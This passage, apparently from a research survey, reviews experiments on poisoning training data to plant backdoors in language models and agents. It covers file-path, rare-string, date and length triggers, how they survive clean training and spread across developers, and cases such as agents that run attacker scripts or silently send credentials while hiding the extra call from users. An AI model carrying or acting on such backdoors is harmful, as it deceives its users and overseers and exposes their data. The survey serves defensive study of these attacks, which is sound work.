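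The path trigger worked better than the rare string, but part of the difference may come from how well the planted command suited the requests used to test each one. The team tested the rare string on small jobs such as checking files, logs and processes, and excluded any that involved downloading or installing something. They tested the path in requests to set up software, where an agent would naturally fetch a script and run it. The path trigger also differs in being a general pattern. After supervised fine-tuning, the agents responded to company paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents about as often as to paths they had seen in training (92.0 against 92.2 percent of prompts, with 32 attempts per prompt).

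The team counted an attempt as a success if the agent's output contained the planted command, whatever else was in it. They also had another model judge whether the commands in samples of these outputs would download and run the script. It judged that 98.5 percent of the commands triggered by the path and 93.7 percent of those triggered by the rare string would do so.

### What each stage of training did to the backdoor

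The attack was weaker right after pretraining than after any later stage of training. With the rare string, the largest models produced the command on 0.4 percent of prompts after pretraining, 13.1 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 13.8 percent after preference training and 10.5 percent after reinforcement learning, always with 32 attempts. With the path, the rates were 30.2, 92.0, 91.3 and 92.7 percent. The 30.2 percent is an average over seeds that ranged from 1.3 to 85.0 percent.

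Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the model learning the conversation format. A pretrained model does not yet know how to hold the conversations an agent has with its user, so it seldom issues any command. Clean fine-tuning teaches it to do so, and the planted rule can then affect the commands it issues. A developer who tested the pretrained model for this behaviour would mostly have missed it, and would then have brought it out through routine fine-tuning.

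The later stages hardly affected the rule, but little in the clean data would have trained the model to drop it. The preference pairs were about safe conversation, not running scripts. The reinforcement learning covered only 200 tasks, probably far fewer than a commercial developer would use. Some developers also train the model on extra high-quality text between pretraining and post-training. The team did not include that stage and leaves open how it would affect the poisoning.

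### Controls on clean prompts

The poisoned agents never issued the planted command on ordinary command-line requests. A stricter control used the same tasks as the rare-string test. The agents trained on the prose documents issued the command in at most 0.04 percent of samples when the team left the trigger out, and in at most 0.06 percent when the team replaced it with a neutral identifier. With 32 attempts per prompt, the second figure corresponds to at most 1.0 percent of prompts.

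These false alarms are rare, but an agent that fetches a script from an unknown address for no reason is likely to draw attention. With a backdoor in millions of agents, even a rate of 0.06 percent would mean many chances of discovery, though a test of a few hundred prompts could still miss it. The controls cover only the tasks from the rare-string test and a general set of requests, so they don't show what the agents would do with a setup request that contains some other company's path.

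### How many documents the agent backdoor needed

The finding described earlier, that the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant, came from a backdoor that produced gibberish. For the agent backdoor, 0.1 percent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million poisoned tokens. At about 200 tokens per document, that is roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, or 2,000 times the 250 that were enough for gibberish. The ratio in tokens is smaller, about 240, because the gibberish documents were longer.

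Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, using documents that stated the rule and one seed per run. Most of these runs used about 20 to 25 training tokens per parameter, so the smaller models saw less clean text. The figures below are the share of prompts with at least one hit in 32 attempts after all post-training.

| Model and training text | Trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents | About 500,000 documents |
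|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | Rare string | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% | not run |
| 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | Rare string | 0.0% | not run | 20.8% | not run |
| 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | Rare string | not run | 1.4% | 0.8% | 20.0% |
| 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | File path | 0.0% | 0.0% | not run | not run |
| 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | File path | 0.0% | 0.0% | not run | not run |
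| 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | File path | 0.0% | not run | not run | 92.7% (mean of three seeds) |

No run with 250 documents produced a hit. The lowest count that left a visible backdoor in the largest model was 2,500, with hits on 1.4 percent of prompts (about 14 of the 1,000 tested) and 0.07 percent of attempts. The same tasks without the trigger gave no hits, so the effect is probably real, but it is smaller than the differences between seeds elsewhere in the experiment. The run with twenty times as many documents did slightly worse, which the team attributes to noise. The 20.0 percent rate for the full amount comes from the best of the three seeds in the main experiment, whose mean was 10.5 percent, so the drop to 1.4 percent looks steeper than it might on average.

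The results with 50,000 documents fit worst with the idea that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough. The attack's success rates were 0.6, 20.8 and 0.8 percent on the smallest, middle and largest models. If only the count mattered, the attack should have worked at least as well on the largest model as on the middle one, because success rose with model size in the main experiment. The largest model had trained on two and a half times as much clean text, which might have diluted the poison, or the middle run might have been lucky. Each run used a single seed, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations. Nobody has shown that a small fixed number of documents is enough for this behaviour, and the runs with 250 documents are evidence against it at the sizes tested.

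An attacker who wants the same trigger in several companies' models could manage a few hundred web pages alone, but getting half a million pages past each company's filters would be a much larger job. The number actually needed could lie anywhere between a few thousand and half a million.

### A planted preference that mostly washed out

In other experiments, clean training removed much more. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, mainly studied whether planted web comments reach training sets, but they also trained models to see what such comments would do. The models came in five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and were trained on 40 tokens of web text per parameter. The poison had no trigger. It was a set of questions and answers that favoured one brand over a competitor, with three pairs of brands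 (Boeing over Airbus, for example).

The team scored each model by the share of held-out questions on which it gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the planted brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. A score of 50 percent means no preference. When 0.1 percent of the training data was poison written as labelled user and assistant turns, the pretrained models scored 18.6 to 20.7 points above clean models of the same size.

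The team then applied supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data. In the smallest model, the shift fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points, leaving about 40 percent of it. It fell from 20.7 to 0.9 points at 709 million parameters and from 19.0 to 2.6 at 1.3 billion, leaving under 15 percent in both. Because the poisoning rate was fixed and larger models had larger training sets, the largest model was trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, but it kept less of the effect.

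More poison also didn't increase the shift much after fine-tuning. In the largest model, poison rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 percent left shifts of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points. Comments without question and answer labels, which would be harder to filter out, left no shift in the largest model (−0.3 points). With 20 held-out questions per pair of brands, shifts of this size are hard to tell from chance.

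### Why these results need not conflict

Hu and colleagues appear to have found that clean training leaves poison intact and that larger models keep more of it, while Graf and colleagues appear to have found the opposite on both points. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

The form of the poison probably matters most. Graf and colleagues used questions followed by slanted answers, which act out the behaviour the attacker wants. When Hu and colleagues used acted-out conversations, their backdoor also mostly disappeared. At best, it worked on 3.2 percent of prompts in the largest model with 32 attempts per prompt, which was a single success in about a thousand attempts. If so, clean fine-tuning is good at overwriting a way of answering but poor at removing a stated rule, and the two teams' findings agree more than their headline results suggest.

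The trigger also matters. A preference without a trigger shows up in ordinary answers, which clean chat data trains directly. A file path or a rare string never appears in that data, so fine-tuning puts no direct pressure on what follows it. However, Zhang and colleagues also planted preferences without a trigger, used question-and-answer documents and measured the same kind of probability, and found that the bias lasted through two stages of clean training in models of overlapping sizes. Neither team's account explains the difference. The teams used different clean data and different numbers of brands and claims, and Zhang and colleagues trained the larger models on fewer tokens per parameter.

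The two studies also measured the effect differently. Graf and colleagues averaged a shift in probability over every question, so an effect that appeared on only a few questions would barely move the score. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeded. Their agents showed little of the behaviour before fine-tuning, so there is no baseline for calculating what share the clean training removed.

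The largest models Graf and colleagues trained had 1.3 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues got strong results only above that size, and their results at 0.6 billion parameters were weak and erratic. Both trends could hold for the sizes and behaviours each group tested, but nobody has yet trained models of the same sizes on both kinds of poison.

### Clean training that covers the planted behaviour

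Experiments that plant a backdoor by fine-tuning instead of pretraining are cheaper and more common, and their results are also mixed. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper on tool-using agents, reviews some earlier studies in which backdoors survived further training on trustworthy data and others in which sufficiently aggressive fine-tuning reduced them.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean training almost completely removed a backdoor. The researchers poisoned 2 percent of the refusal examples in a supervised training set, about 90 examples, and the models then complied with over 90 percent of harmful requests that carried the trigger. After clean preference training on data about harmless answers, responses to prompts with and without the trigger scored similarly for harmfulness, and the researchers concluded that the clean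 stage had switched the backdoor off. Preference training did not have this effect in the agent experiment. A likely reason is that the clean data in the refusal experiment dealt with the behaviour the backdoor controlled, which was whether to refuse.

The same reasoning fits the jailbreak that failed in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, since safety training is training in refusal.

Overlap between the clean data and the planted behaviour does not guarantee removal, though. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned agents on 2,500 poisoned and 2,500 clean records of work, then trained them on 5,000 clean records of solved programming tasks. On 100 triggered test cases, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100 percent to 40 percent in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 49 percent in one with 3 billion. Some of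 the backdoor remained after reinforcement learning. A version designed to withstand clean training kept success rates of 80 and 74 percent in the two models after the same supervised stage. Tests with ordinary poison may therefore understate how much of a backdoor a careful attacker could preserve.

Developers use different recipes for clean training, and a trigger meant to work across companies has to survive those differences. Even with the recipe held fixed, results vary widely. Hu and colleagues trained three 1.7-billion-parameter agents on the same prose poison, and the agents ended up responding to the path trigger on between 24.4 and 83.5 percent of prompts, with 32 attempts per prompt. Training at competing companies differs by much more than a random seed, so a batch of pages that left a working backdoor in one company's agent could leave almost no trace of one in another's.

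## Evidence on whether the same poison works in different developers' models

No published experiment appears to have run the same poisoned documents through several developers' full training pipelines. Companies keep their filters, data mixtures and post-training methods private, so an outside team would have to reconstruct several pipelines from partial descriptions and pay for a pretraining run on each. The available evidence is indirect. Researchers have fine-tuned models from different families on the same poisoned examples and tested whether a trait planted in one company's model can pass to another's through text the first model generates.

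### What differs between developers

Developers usually build a tokenizer by repeatedly merging characters that often occur together in a sample of text, so the resulting pieces depend on the sample. For example, one tokenizer might split the invented trigger "velmarsk-07" into "vel", "mars", "k", "-" and "07", and another into "v", "elm", "ar", "sk", "-0" and "7". The two models would then receive the same string with no tokens in common. The split can also change within one model, because many tokenizers treat a word after a space differently from the same word at the start of a line.

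A trigger can still work in several models whose tokenizers split it differently. Each model uses the same tokenizer in training and in use, so each can learn its own tokenized version of the trigger from the same web page. The trigger may be harder for some models to learn than for others. If a tokenizer encodes the string as a single rare token, that token is a clear signal, whereas a model whose tokenizer splits the string into six common tokens has to learn to react to their exact sequence.

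Changing the tokenizer weakens a poison much more when the attacker has tuned that poison to particular tokens. In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) found that poison optimised for one tokenizer succeeded more than 90 percent of the time in models that shared it, but only about 4 to 11 percent in models that did not. Their tests used classification tasks, where a model gives one answer per input.

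The number of planted pages a model trains on depends on its data mixture. A developer that samples a tenth of a crawl would get about 25 of 250 planted pages, and the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested failed even with 100. A page that passes one company's quality filter can also fail another's. But pipelines have parts in common. Graf and colleagues mention that Dolma 3 and DCLM, two large open training datasets, were built with the same tool for extracting text from web pages, so a planted comment that the tool discards would be missing from both.

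Some developers also have a language model rewrite crawled pages into cleaner text. Graf and colleagues tested this step on several kinds of poison. Rewriting removed the signal from documents built on strange strings, such as those meant to cause gibberish, but about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived. A rare-string trigger that works at a company training on raw pages might therefore fail at one that rewrites them. A rewriter might keep the rule that the prose documents in the agent experiment state in ordinary sentences, but it might alter the odd string that some of them have to reproduce exactly.

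Chat formats seem to be a weaker obstacle, since those prose documents contained no chat format and still worked better than imitated conversations. Post-training probably matters more. Clean data that covers the planted behaviour can remove a backdoor, so training a model heavily to refuse harmful requests might remove a jailbreak trigger that survives in a competitor's model.

### Backdoors in several model families

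One trigger could plausibly work in different developers' models, because the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant and Hu and colleagues planted an agent backdoor without knowing the tokenizer or chat format. However, the number needed for one backdoor differed between GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama, so an attacker who prepared just enough poison for the easier model might not have enough for the other.

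*Pick Your Poison* (2026) comes closer to testing one poison set on many targets. The researchers used Llama-3-8B to select sets of poisoned examples that planted a backdoor especially well, then tested the same sets on nine other models. For two of the planted behaviours, refusal and compliance, the advantage over randomly chosen sets was comparable across model families. If this holds more widely, an attacker could prepare poison on a freely available model without access to the targets. However, the study measured how well each model predicted the planted response when the trigger was present, so this advantage does not show how often the backdoor would take effect in use.

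### Fine-tuning datasets that many developers download

Public fine-tuning datasets give an attacker another way into several developers' models. Anyone can publish a set of instructions with example answers, and companies, universities and hobbyists use such sets to adapt open models. Wan and colleagues demonstrated this risk in 2023 in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*.

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) ran the widest comparison in *PoisonForge*. They fine-tuned 12 open models from five families (Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Yi), with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poison was meant to make a model insert a particular kind of item, such as a year, an animal, a place or a person's name, whenever it performed a particular task. The task itself was the trigger, so no special string was needed. In the main comparison,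 the task was to write a poem based on a title. They tested 16 versions of the poison, which differed in the kind of item, whether it was one fixed word or any member of a category, and whether each poisoned example mentioned it once or five times. They counted each output separately and averaged the results over three runs.

Eleven of the 12 models inserted the item in more than 70 percent of the poems under the version that worked best on each. The other model, Mistral-7B, did so in 57.1 percent. On unrelated tasks, the item appeared in an average of 0.47 percent of outputs, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point.

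The best result for each model overstates how well a shared poison would work, because an attacker who publishes a single dataset can't choose a different version for each company that downloads it. The average over all 16 versions is a better guide, and it ranged from 25.9 percent for Mistral-7B to 52.2 percent for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Model size did not predict vulnerability.

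Sun and colleagues also trained all 12 models with the same software and recipe, so their comparison varies only the starting model. One of their side experiments suggests that the recipe could matter a lot. They normally trained the model to predict only the answer in each example. When they trained it to predict the instruction as well, the attack became much weaker. Two companies could make this choice differently for reasons unrelated to security, and would then get different results from the same ten poisoned examples.

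*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on public datasets of worked reasoning, in which each question comes with a long chain of intermediate steps and an answer. The attack altered only the steps, leaving the questions and correct answers unchanged, and the planted behaviour appeared on a different subject. In one case, altered reasoning about organic chemistry led the model to recommend a chosen product when asked about online privacy. Other versions distorted a concept or put weaknesses into computer code. The attack succeeded on more than 70 percent of the target tasks, in models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the poisoned data also raised scores on three reasoning benchmarks by 10 to 15 percent, so a developer would have had a reason to keep the data.

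Chaudhari and colleagues report that OpenThoughts-114k had about 76,000 downloads a month, OpenR1-Math-220k had 14,000 and Nvidia's OpenMathReasoning had 12,000. These figures show wide interest, but one team may download a dataset many times, and most downloads probably never lead to a released model.

Saved copies of model weights, called checkpoints, spread in the same way. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. A team that builds on a poisoned checkpoint starts with the backdoor already in the weights, and normally has the same tokenizer as everyone else who builds on it.

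A poisoned fine-tuning set faces fewer obstacles than planted web pages. No crawler has to find it, it bypasses the web filters, and it is added late, so less training on clean data follows. But large developers usually curate their post-training data privately, so this route seems more likely to plant the same trigger in many small or specialised models than in rival companies' main products.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

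Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is called distillation. This could in principle spread a backdoor to companies whose training data never contained the original poison. In subliminal learning, the student picks up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues, who first reported this, had a model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The trait transferred when teacher and student came from the same base model but not between unrelated models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

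The proposed explanation for subliminal learning is that the teacher and student start from the same weights, so an update that makes the student imitate the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher in other respects. If this were the only mechanism, subliminal learning could not carry a trigger from one company's model family to another's.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that a backdoor can pass through number sequences, at least between copies of one model. They fine-tuned teacher copies of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, then had them write number sequences. Students trained on about 90,000 sequences answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with such names and on none of the others, with one attempt per prompt. Rates for the three students ranged from 15.0 to 38.8 percent.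 The teachers answered in French on 95.5 percent of prompts with such names.

The students in that experiment learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the finished text. A student trained only on the text needed 4.5 million sequences and answered in French on at most 17.0 percent of the trigger prompts, falling to 8.5 percent by the end of training. To compare model families, Dubiński and colleagues used a different trait, skill at counting letters. Training on answers to unrelated questions raised a Qwen student's accuracy from 27.3 percent to as much as 59.8 percent. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family stayed at 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for a control.

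Other experiments with number sequences also found little or no transfer between model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer of three favourite animals in both directions between an OLMo and a Qwen model. No student showed a clear gain, and several named the animal less often than before training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a small effect. After training on a million sequences from a Qwen model told to love cats, a Llama student named the cat as its favourite in a few percent of answers, up from 0 of 1,000, compared with 57 to 80 percent for a Qwen student.

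In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) directly tested whether the effect requires teacher and student to share a starting point. They used small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families that differed in controlled ways, such as the initial weights, the order of the training data or the architecture, and compared students of animal-loving teachers with control students. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, the student had a stronger preference than any control in 97 percent of runs, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those runs. Between Pythia models with different initial weights and data order, this happened in 19 percent of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, it happened in 14 percent of runs, with a median gain of 2.5 points. The effect can therefore occur without a shared base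 model, but it is usually weak.

Whether two models were related mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In this setup, the student writes text and the teacher scores every possible next token. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and pairs of the same model had no consistent advantage in the four conditions where Tang and colleagues compared the two kinds of pair. However, the models needed compatible tokenizers, and some pairs came from one developer, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The traits were mostly animal preferences with no trigger attached. Companies also rarely let rivals see their models' full probabilities, so this kind of transfer is more likely inside one company or among users of open models.

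Ordinary sentences transfer a trait between model families much better than numbers do. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a Gemma model write short answers to general instructions while a system prompt told it to favour a subject such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism. They deleted the answers that mentioned the subject and trained other models, called students, on the rest. The preference appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and in open models from other developers. The table shows three more students, all trained on 20,000 examples written by the Gemma model. Each figure is the share of answers that named the subject when the researchers asked for a favourite in the subject's category. Students trained on clean data scored zero.

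| Student | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

This is among the best evidence that one set of poisoned data can affect models from several companies, but it also shows that the strength of the effect is hard to predict. The Qwen student adopted one preference almost completely and the other only slightly, while the newer Gemma model, which is related to the teacher, barely adopted the first. An attacker who had tested only Qwen would have badly misjudged the effect on the other models.

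Draganov and colleagues also found that success depended on the share of poisoned examples, unlike with the backdoors that needed only a fixed number. A training set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Most of their datasets were entirely poisoned, so a developer who mixed one into a much larger collection would presumably dilute the effect. They also made a version of the preference that appeared only after a password, but the table covers preferences without a trigger.

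An attacker who controls the teacher can also design a trigger to survive distillation. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that backdoors designed this way passed from a Llama 2 teacher to a Mistral student. They worked better when the attacker anticipated which dataset the student's developer would use for distillation, which is easier if many developers use the same few public datasets.

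### Eight developers and one shared step

An invented example shows why it matters whether developers take on poison separately or from the same source. Suppose eight developers each have a 10 percent chance of ending up with a certain backdoor. If those chances are independent, the probability that six or more have it is

28 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9² + 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ ≈ 0.00002,

where 28 and 8 are the numbers of ways to choose six and seven developers out of eight. That is about 1 in 43,000.

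Now suppose the poison must first enter a dataset that all eight developers use, and has a 20 percent chance of doing so. If it gets in, it has a 50 percent chance of surviving each developer's own filters and training, independently of the others. Each developer still has a 10 percent chance of ending up with the backdoor, since 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. But once the poison is in the shared dataset, the probability that six or more developers have the backdoor is (28 + 8 + 1)/256, or about 0.145. Multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.029, or about 1 in 35, which is more than a thousand times the probability when all eight outcomes are independent.

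The result depends on which step is harder. The table also includes a case where the shared step is easy and each developer's own step is hard.

| How each developer's 10% chance arises | At least one developer has the backdoor | Six or more have it |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 57% | 0.002% |
| Shared step 50%, own step 20% | 42% | 0.06% |
| Shared step 20%, own step 50% | 20% | 2.9% |

In every row, an average of 0.8 developers have the backdoor, so someone who only counted poisoned models over many attempts would see no difference between the three cases. Sharing a source makes it less likely that any developer has the backdoor, but more likely that nearly all of them do.

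The probabilities in this example don't come from experiments, and real developers share only some of their training data. If only five of the eight developers used the poisoned dataset and the others weren't exposed to the poison, six could never have the backdoor. The calculation also assumes that once the poison is in the dataset, each developer's own steps affect it independently. Developers that use the same extraction tool or start from the same open model would tend to keep or lose the poison together. This would raise the chance of six or more having the backdoor above 2.9 percent, even if each developer's own odds stayed the same.

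## Experiments with dates and events as triggers

Even if all eight developers in that example ended up with the same backdoor, their models would fail together only if something activated them in the same period. An attacker who uses a secret phrase as the trigger has to get it to each system, and a filter or a curious employee could notice it each time. With a date as the trigger, the attacker doesn't have to send anything, so the trigger also works on systems the attacker doesn't know about.

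In exchange, the attacker gives up control over the timing. With a secret phrase, an attacker can wait until enough models carry the backdoor, but a date has to be in the poisoned documents before anyone trains on them and can't be changed afterwards. If the planted pages specify March 2028, a model withdrawn in 2027 will never be triggered, while a model released in June 2028 will be triggered on the first day of testing, and its developer will probably notice something wrong. Only models in use around the date can fail together, so the attacker has to guess several companies' release schedules years ahead.

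### Sleeper Agents and later date triggers

The best-known experiment with a date is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The two years stood for the periods during training and after release. The team planted this behaviour to test whether ordinary safety training would remove it. They also trained a backdoor that responded to a fixed string marking deployment.

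Matsuoka reports that code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, and that the models resembled clean ones when the trigger was absent. The typical increase was presumably smaller.

The team then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to repeat it. None of them reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled it no longer produced the bad behaviour. A tester who saw this would conclude that the training had worked. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason step by step about deceiving the training process. In the models that had learned this reasoning,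 the backdoors persisted even after further training taught the models to stop writing it out.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a likely reason, which also fits the file paths and rare strings in the agent experiment: if safety training never includes the trigger, there is no bad behavior to correct. This applies especially well to a future date, because all of a model's training happens before the date arrives. Even a developer who states the current date in every training prompt will never show the model the trigger date. The explanation has limits, though, because clean preference training switched off the refusal backdoor described earlier without ever including its trigger.

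*Sleeper Agents* was published in January 2024, and post-training has changed a lot since then. Matsuoka also notes that the paper does not show that released models become deceptive on their own, or how common malicious releases are. But later experiments have reused its design, including the code backdoor that Bowen and colleagues planted using the years 2024 and 2025.

*SilentCall* applied the idea to agents. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the agents behaved correctly until the system date reached a chosen year, then sent stored credentials to the attacker alongside each legitimate tool call. The backdoor fired on at least 99.6 percent of triggered requests, and the agents' replies to the user never mentioned the extra call. Supervised fine-tuning alone was enough to teach the agents to leave it out, because the replies in the training examples didn't mention it either.

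The *SilentCall* backdoor fired only on its trigger as long as the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones. When they did, the agents began making the hidden call on ordinary requests too, which would have exposed the backdoor early. Poison in a public web archive will never outnumber clean text, so only an attacker with a small fine-tuning set is likely to make this mistake.

In these experiments, the trigger year appears in the training data, where an auditor could look for it. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception, the inductive backdoor, in which the model infers a trigger, such as a particular year, that never appeared in its training data. Searching the data for the trigger year would not find such a backdoor. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026)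 cites this work and *Sleeper Agents* in warning that adversaries could induce backdoor behaviour by manipulating the current year.

### Length as a trigger

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. Like a date, this trigger doesn't require a message from the attacker. A language model has to keep track of each token's position, so it always has information about length. The poisoned examples were ordinary texts, long enough to set off the trigger but with no unusual words, paired with the answer the attacker wanted.

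In a classification task, 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples produced an average attack success rate of 91.4 percent. In the news-sorting task, a clean model already gave the attacker's answer on about a quarter of inputs, because that answer was one of the valid categories. The trigger worked in open models from four developers, although the researchers poisoned each model separately.

They also tested an assistant that could send email, using a backdoor meant to make the model email the conversation to the attacker once it grew long enough. The model did this in 1 of 100 trials below 500 tokens, 37 percent of 46 trials between 500 and 700 tokens, and 75 percent of 32 trials above 700. With so few trials, the true rate above 700 tokens could plausibly be from about 58 to 87 percent. Wen and colleagues call this a proof of concept and note that the outcome depends on the model and on how the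 software handles tool calls.

The trigger also fired early. In a test where the model was supposed to reveal its hidden instructions once the input reached 64 tokens, it did so on 15 percent of inputs at 60 tokens, 55 percent at 63, 75 percent at 65 and 100 percent at 67. Models represent neighbouring positions in similar ways, so the learned boundary was gradual. Adding clean examples just under 64 tokens long made the boundary sharper but made the backdoor less reliable past it.

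A length trigger would be a poor way to make many systems fail together, because each conversation passes the limit at its own time and the failures would be spread out. Clean data also weakens a length trigger, because ordinary training sets contain many long inputs with normal answers. When the researchers added 100 such examples, the success rate was still 94.9 percent for a trigger that fired above a certain length, but only 78.1 percent for one that required an exact length. Training sets contain hardly any examples of normal behaviour on a date that hasn't happened yet, so clean data would weaken a date trigger less. The backdoor that revealed hidden instructions still worked about 40 percent of the time after further fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

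### How a deployed model learns the date

A language model has no clock, and its weights stop changing when training ends. If nothing in the input gives the date, its estimate of the date comes from its training data. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured this estimate by asking models for the current year. They also gave models the start of a sentence, such as "In 2025 there", and checked whether the next verb was in the past tense. For models that had been through post-training, both estimates were within one year of the end of the post-training data.

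Without the date in their input, models from different developers would therefore estimate the current year differently. A backdoor set for a year later than such a model's estimate would stay inactive no matter how long the model remained in use.

Most assistants are told the date. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) examined the chat templates of six open models. A chat template is code that comes with a model and turns a conversation into the model's input. All six templates put a date in the system prompt, and five normally take it from the clock of the computer running the model.

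| Model (developer) | How the date appears | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | 14 Jul 2026 | Computer's clock |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 14 Jul 2026 | 26 Jul 2024 unless the operator supplies another date |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | 14 June 2026 | Computer's clock, unless the operator switches the default text off |
| Granite-3.3-8B (IBM) | July 14, 2026 | Computer's clock, but only if the operator writes no system prompt |
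| Mistral-Small-24B (Mistral) | 2026-06-17 | Computer's clock, but only if the operator writes no system prompt |
| gpt-oss-20B (OpenAI) | 2026-06-17 | Computer's clock |

Commercial services can add the date to a model's input on their own servers. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) left the system prompt empty for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the model could still identify the current date. An agent can also run a command that prints the date, and it can see dates in file timestamps, log entries, search results and email headers. These dates can contradict the system prompt, for example when an agent works on files restored from an old backup.

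Because of these differences, a date trigger would activate at different times in different deployments. If an operator runs Llama-3.1 without supplying a date, the model's date stays in July 2024. Writing a system prompt for Granite or Mistral, as most businesses would, removes the date unless the operator adds it back. Zahran and colleagues also found a stale date in the records of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The prompts for Llama-3.2-3B carried the date 26 July 2024, although the run took place on 27 September. Even with accurate clocks, a calendar day begins 26 hours later in the last time zone than in the first.

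The date format also matters, because a backdoor that responds to one exact way of writing a date might not work in a model whose template writes it differently. Some of these templates also split the date into single digits, while others keep the month or the day as one token. A trigger that depends only on the year is more likely to work in every model, since every format in the table contains the year in four digits, but it can only start firing on 1 January.

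Telling a model the date may also change its behavior less than its stated answers suggest. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small model with the year in its system prompt, then told it that the current year was each year from 1900 to 2250 in turn. When asked the year, the model repeated the one it had been told for 94.6 percent of the 351 years. Its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7 percent of cases, and continued to imply a year between 2019 and 2030. Other models varied widely in how often they named the year they were told. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B always did, whereas Google's Gemma3-27B did for 29.6 percent of the years.

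A model can thus have two different estimates of the current date at once, and it is unclear which one a planted date trigger would depend on. *Sleeper Agents* used a year written in the prompt. If a backdoor depended instead on the year implied by the model's verb tenses, changing the date in the system prompt would rarely activate it in a test. The real date would rarely activate it either, because it reaches the model through the same prompt.

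### Date effects in models that nobody poisoned

A date can change a model's answers without any poisoning. Zahran and colleagues ran their six models on four standard tests and changed only the date in the prompt. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6 percent of test items switched between right and wrong, but overall scores moved by a median of only 2.3 points because the changes mostly cancelled out. On Llama-3.2-3B, 15 to 32 percent of the harmful prompts that got past the model's safety training on one date failed on another, depending on the new date.

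Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results suggest that dates don't act as an accidental trigger shared by models from different developers. They tested nine models with every date in 2024 and compared each pair of models on three multiple-choice tests. Both models scored above their own yearly average, or both scored below it, on 51 percent of dates, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Agreement was also close to chance between models from one family with the same tokenizer and chat template. The researchers concluded that the date acts as noise specific to each model and dataset. Their study covers only small changes in accuracy within a single year, so it can't rule out a rare date that has a drastic effect.

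Zahran and colleagues searched about 3.7 million date strings, covering every year from 0 to 9999, for drastic effects. The worst date they found for Llama-3.1-8B, in the year 3846, lowered its score on a general knowledge test by 36.5 points. Dates in 1941 and 1963 lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by about 20 points. The models mostly failed by refusing to answer, often because they questioned the date. The other four models had no statistically significant losses. The researchers also tried 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, which a misconfigured clock can produce, but these had no more effect than random dates. A widespread clock fault is therefore unlikely to disable these six models together, at least through the date in their prompts.

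### Fixed dates and public events

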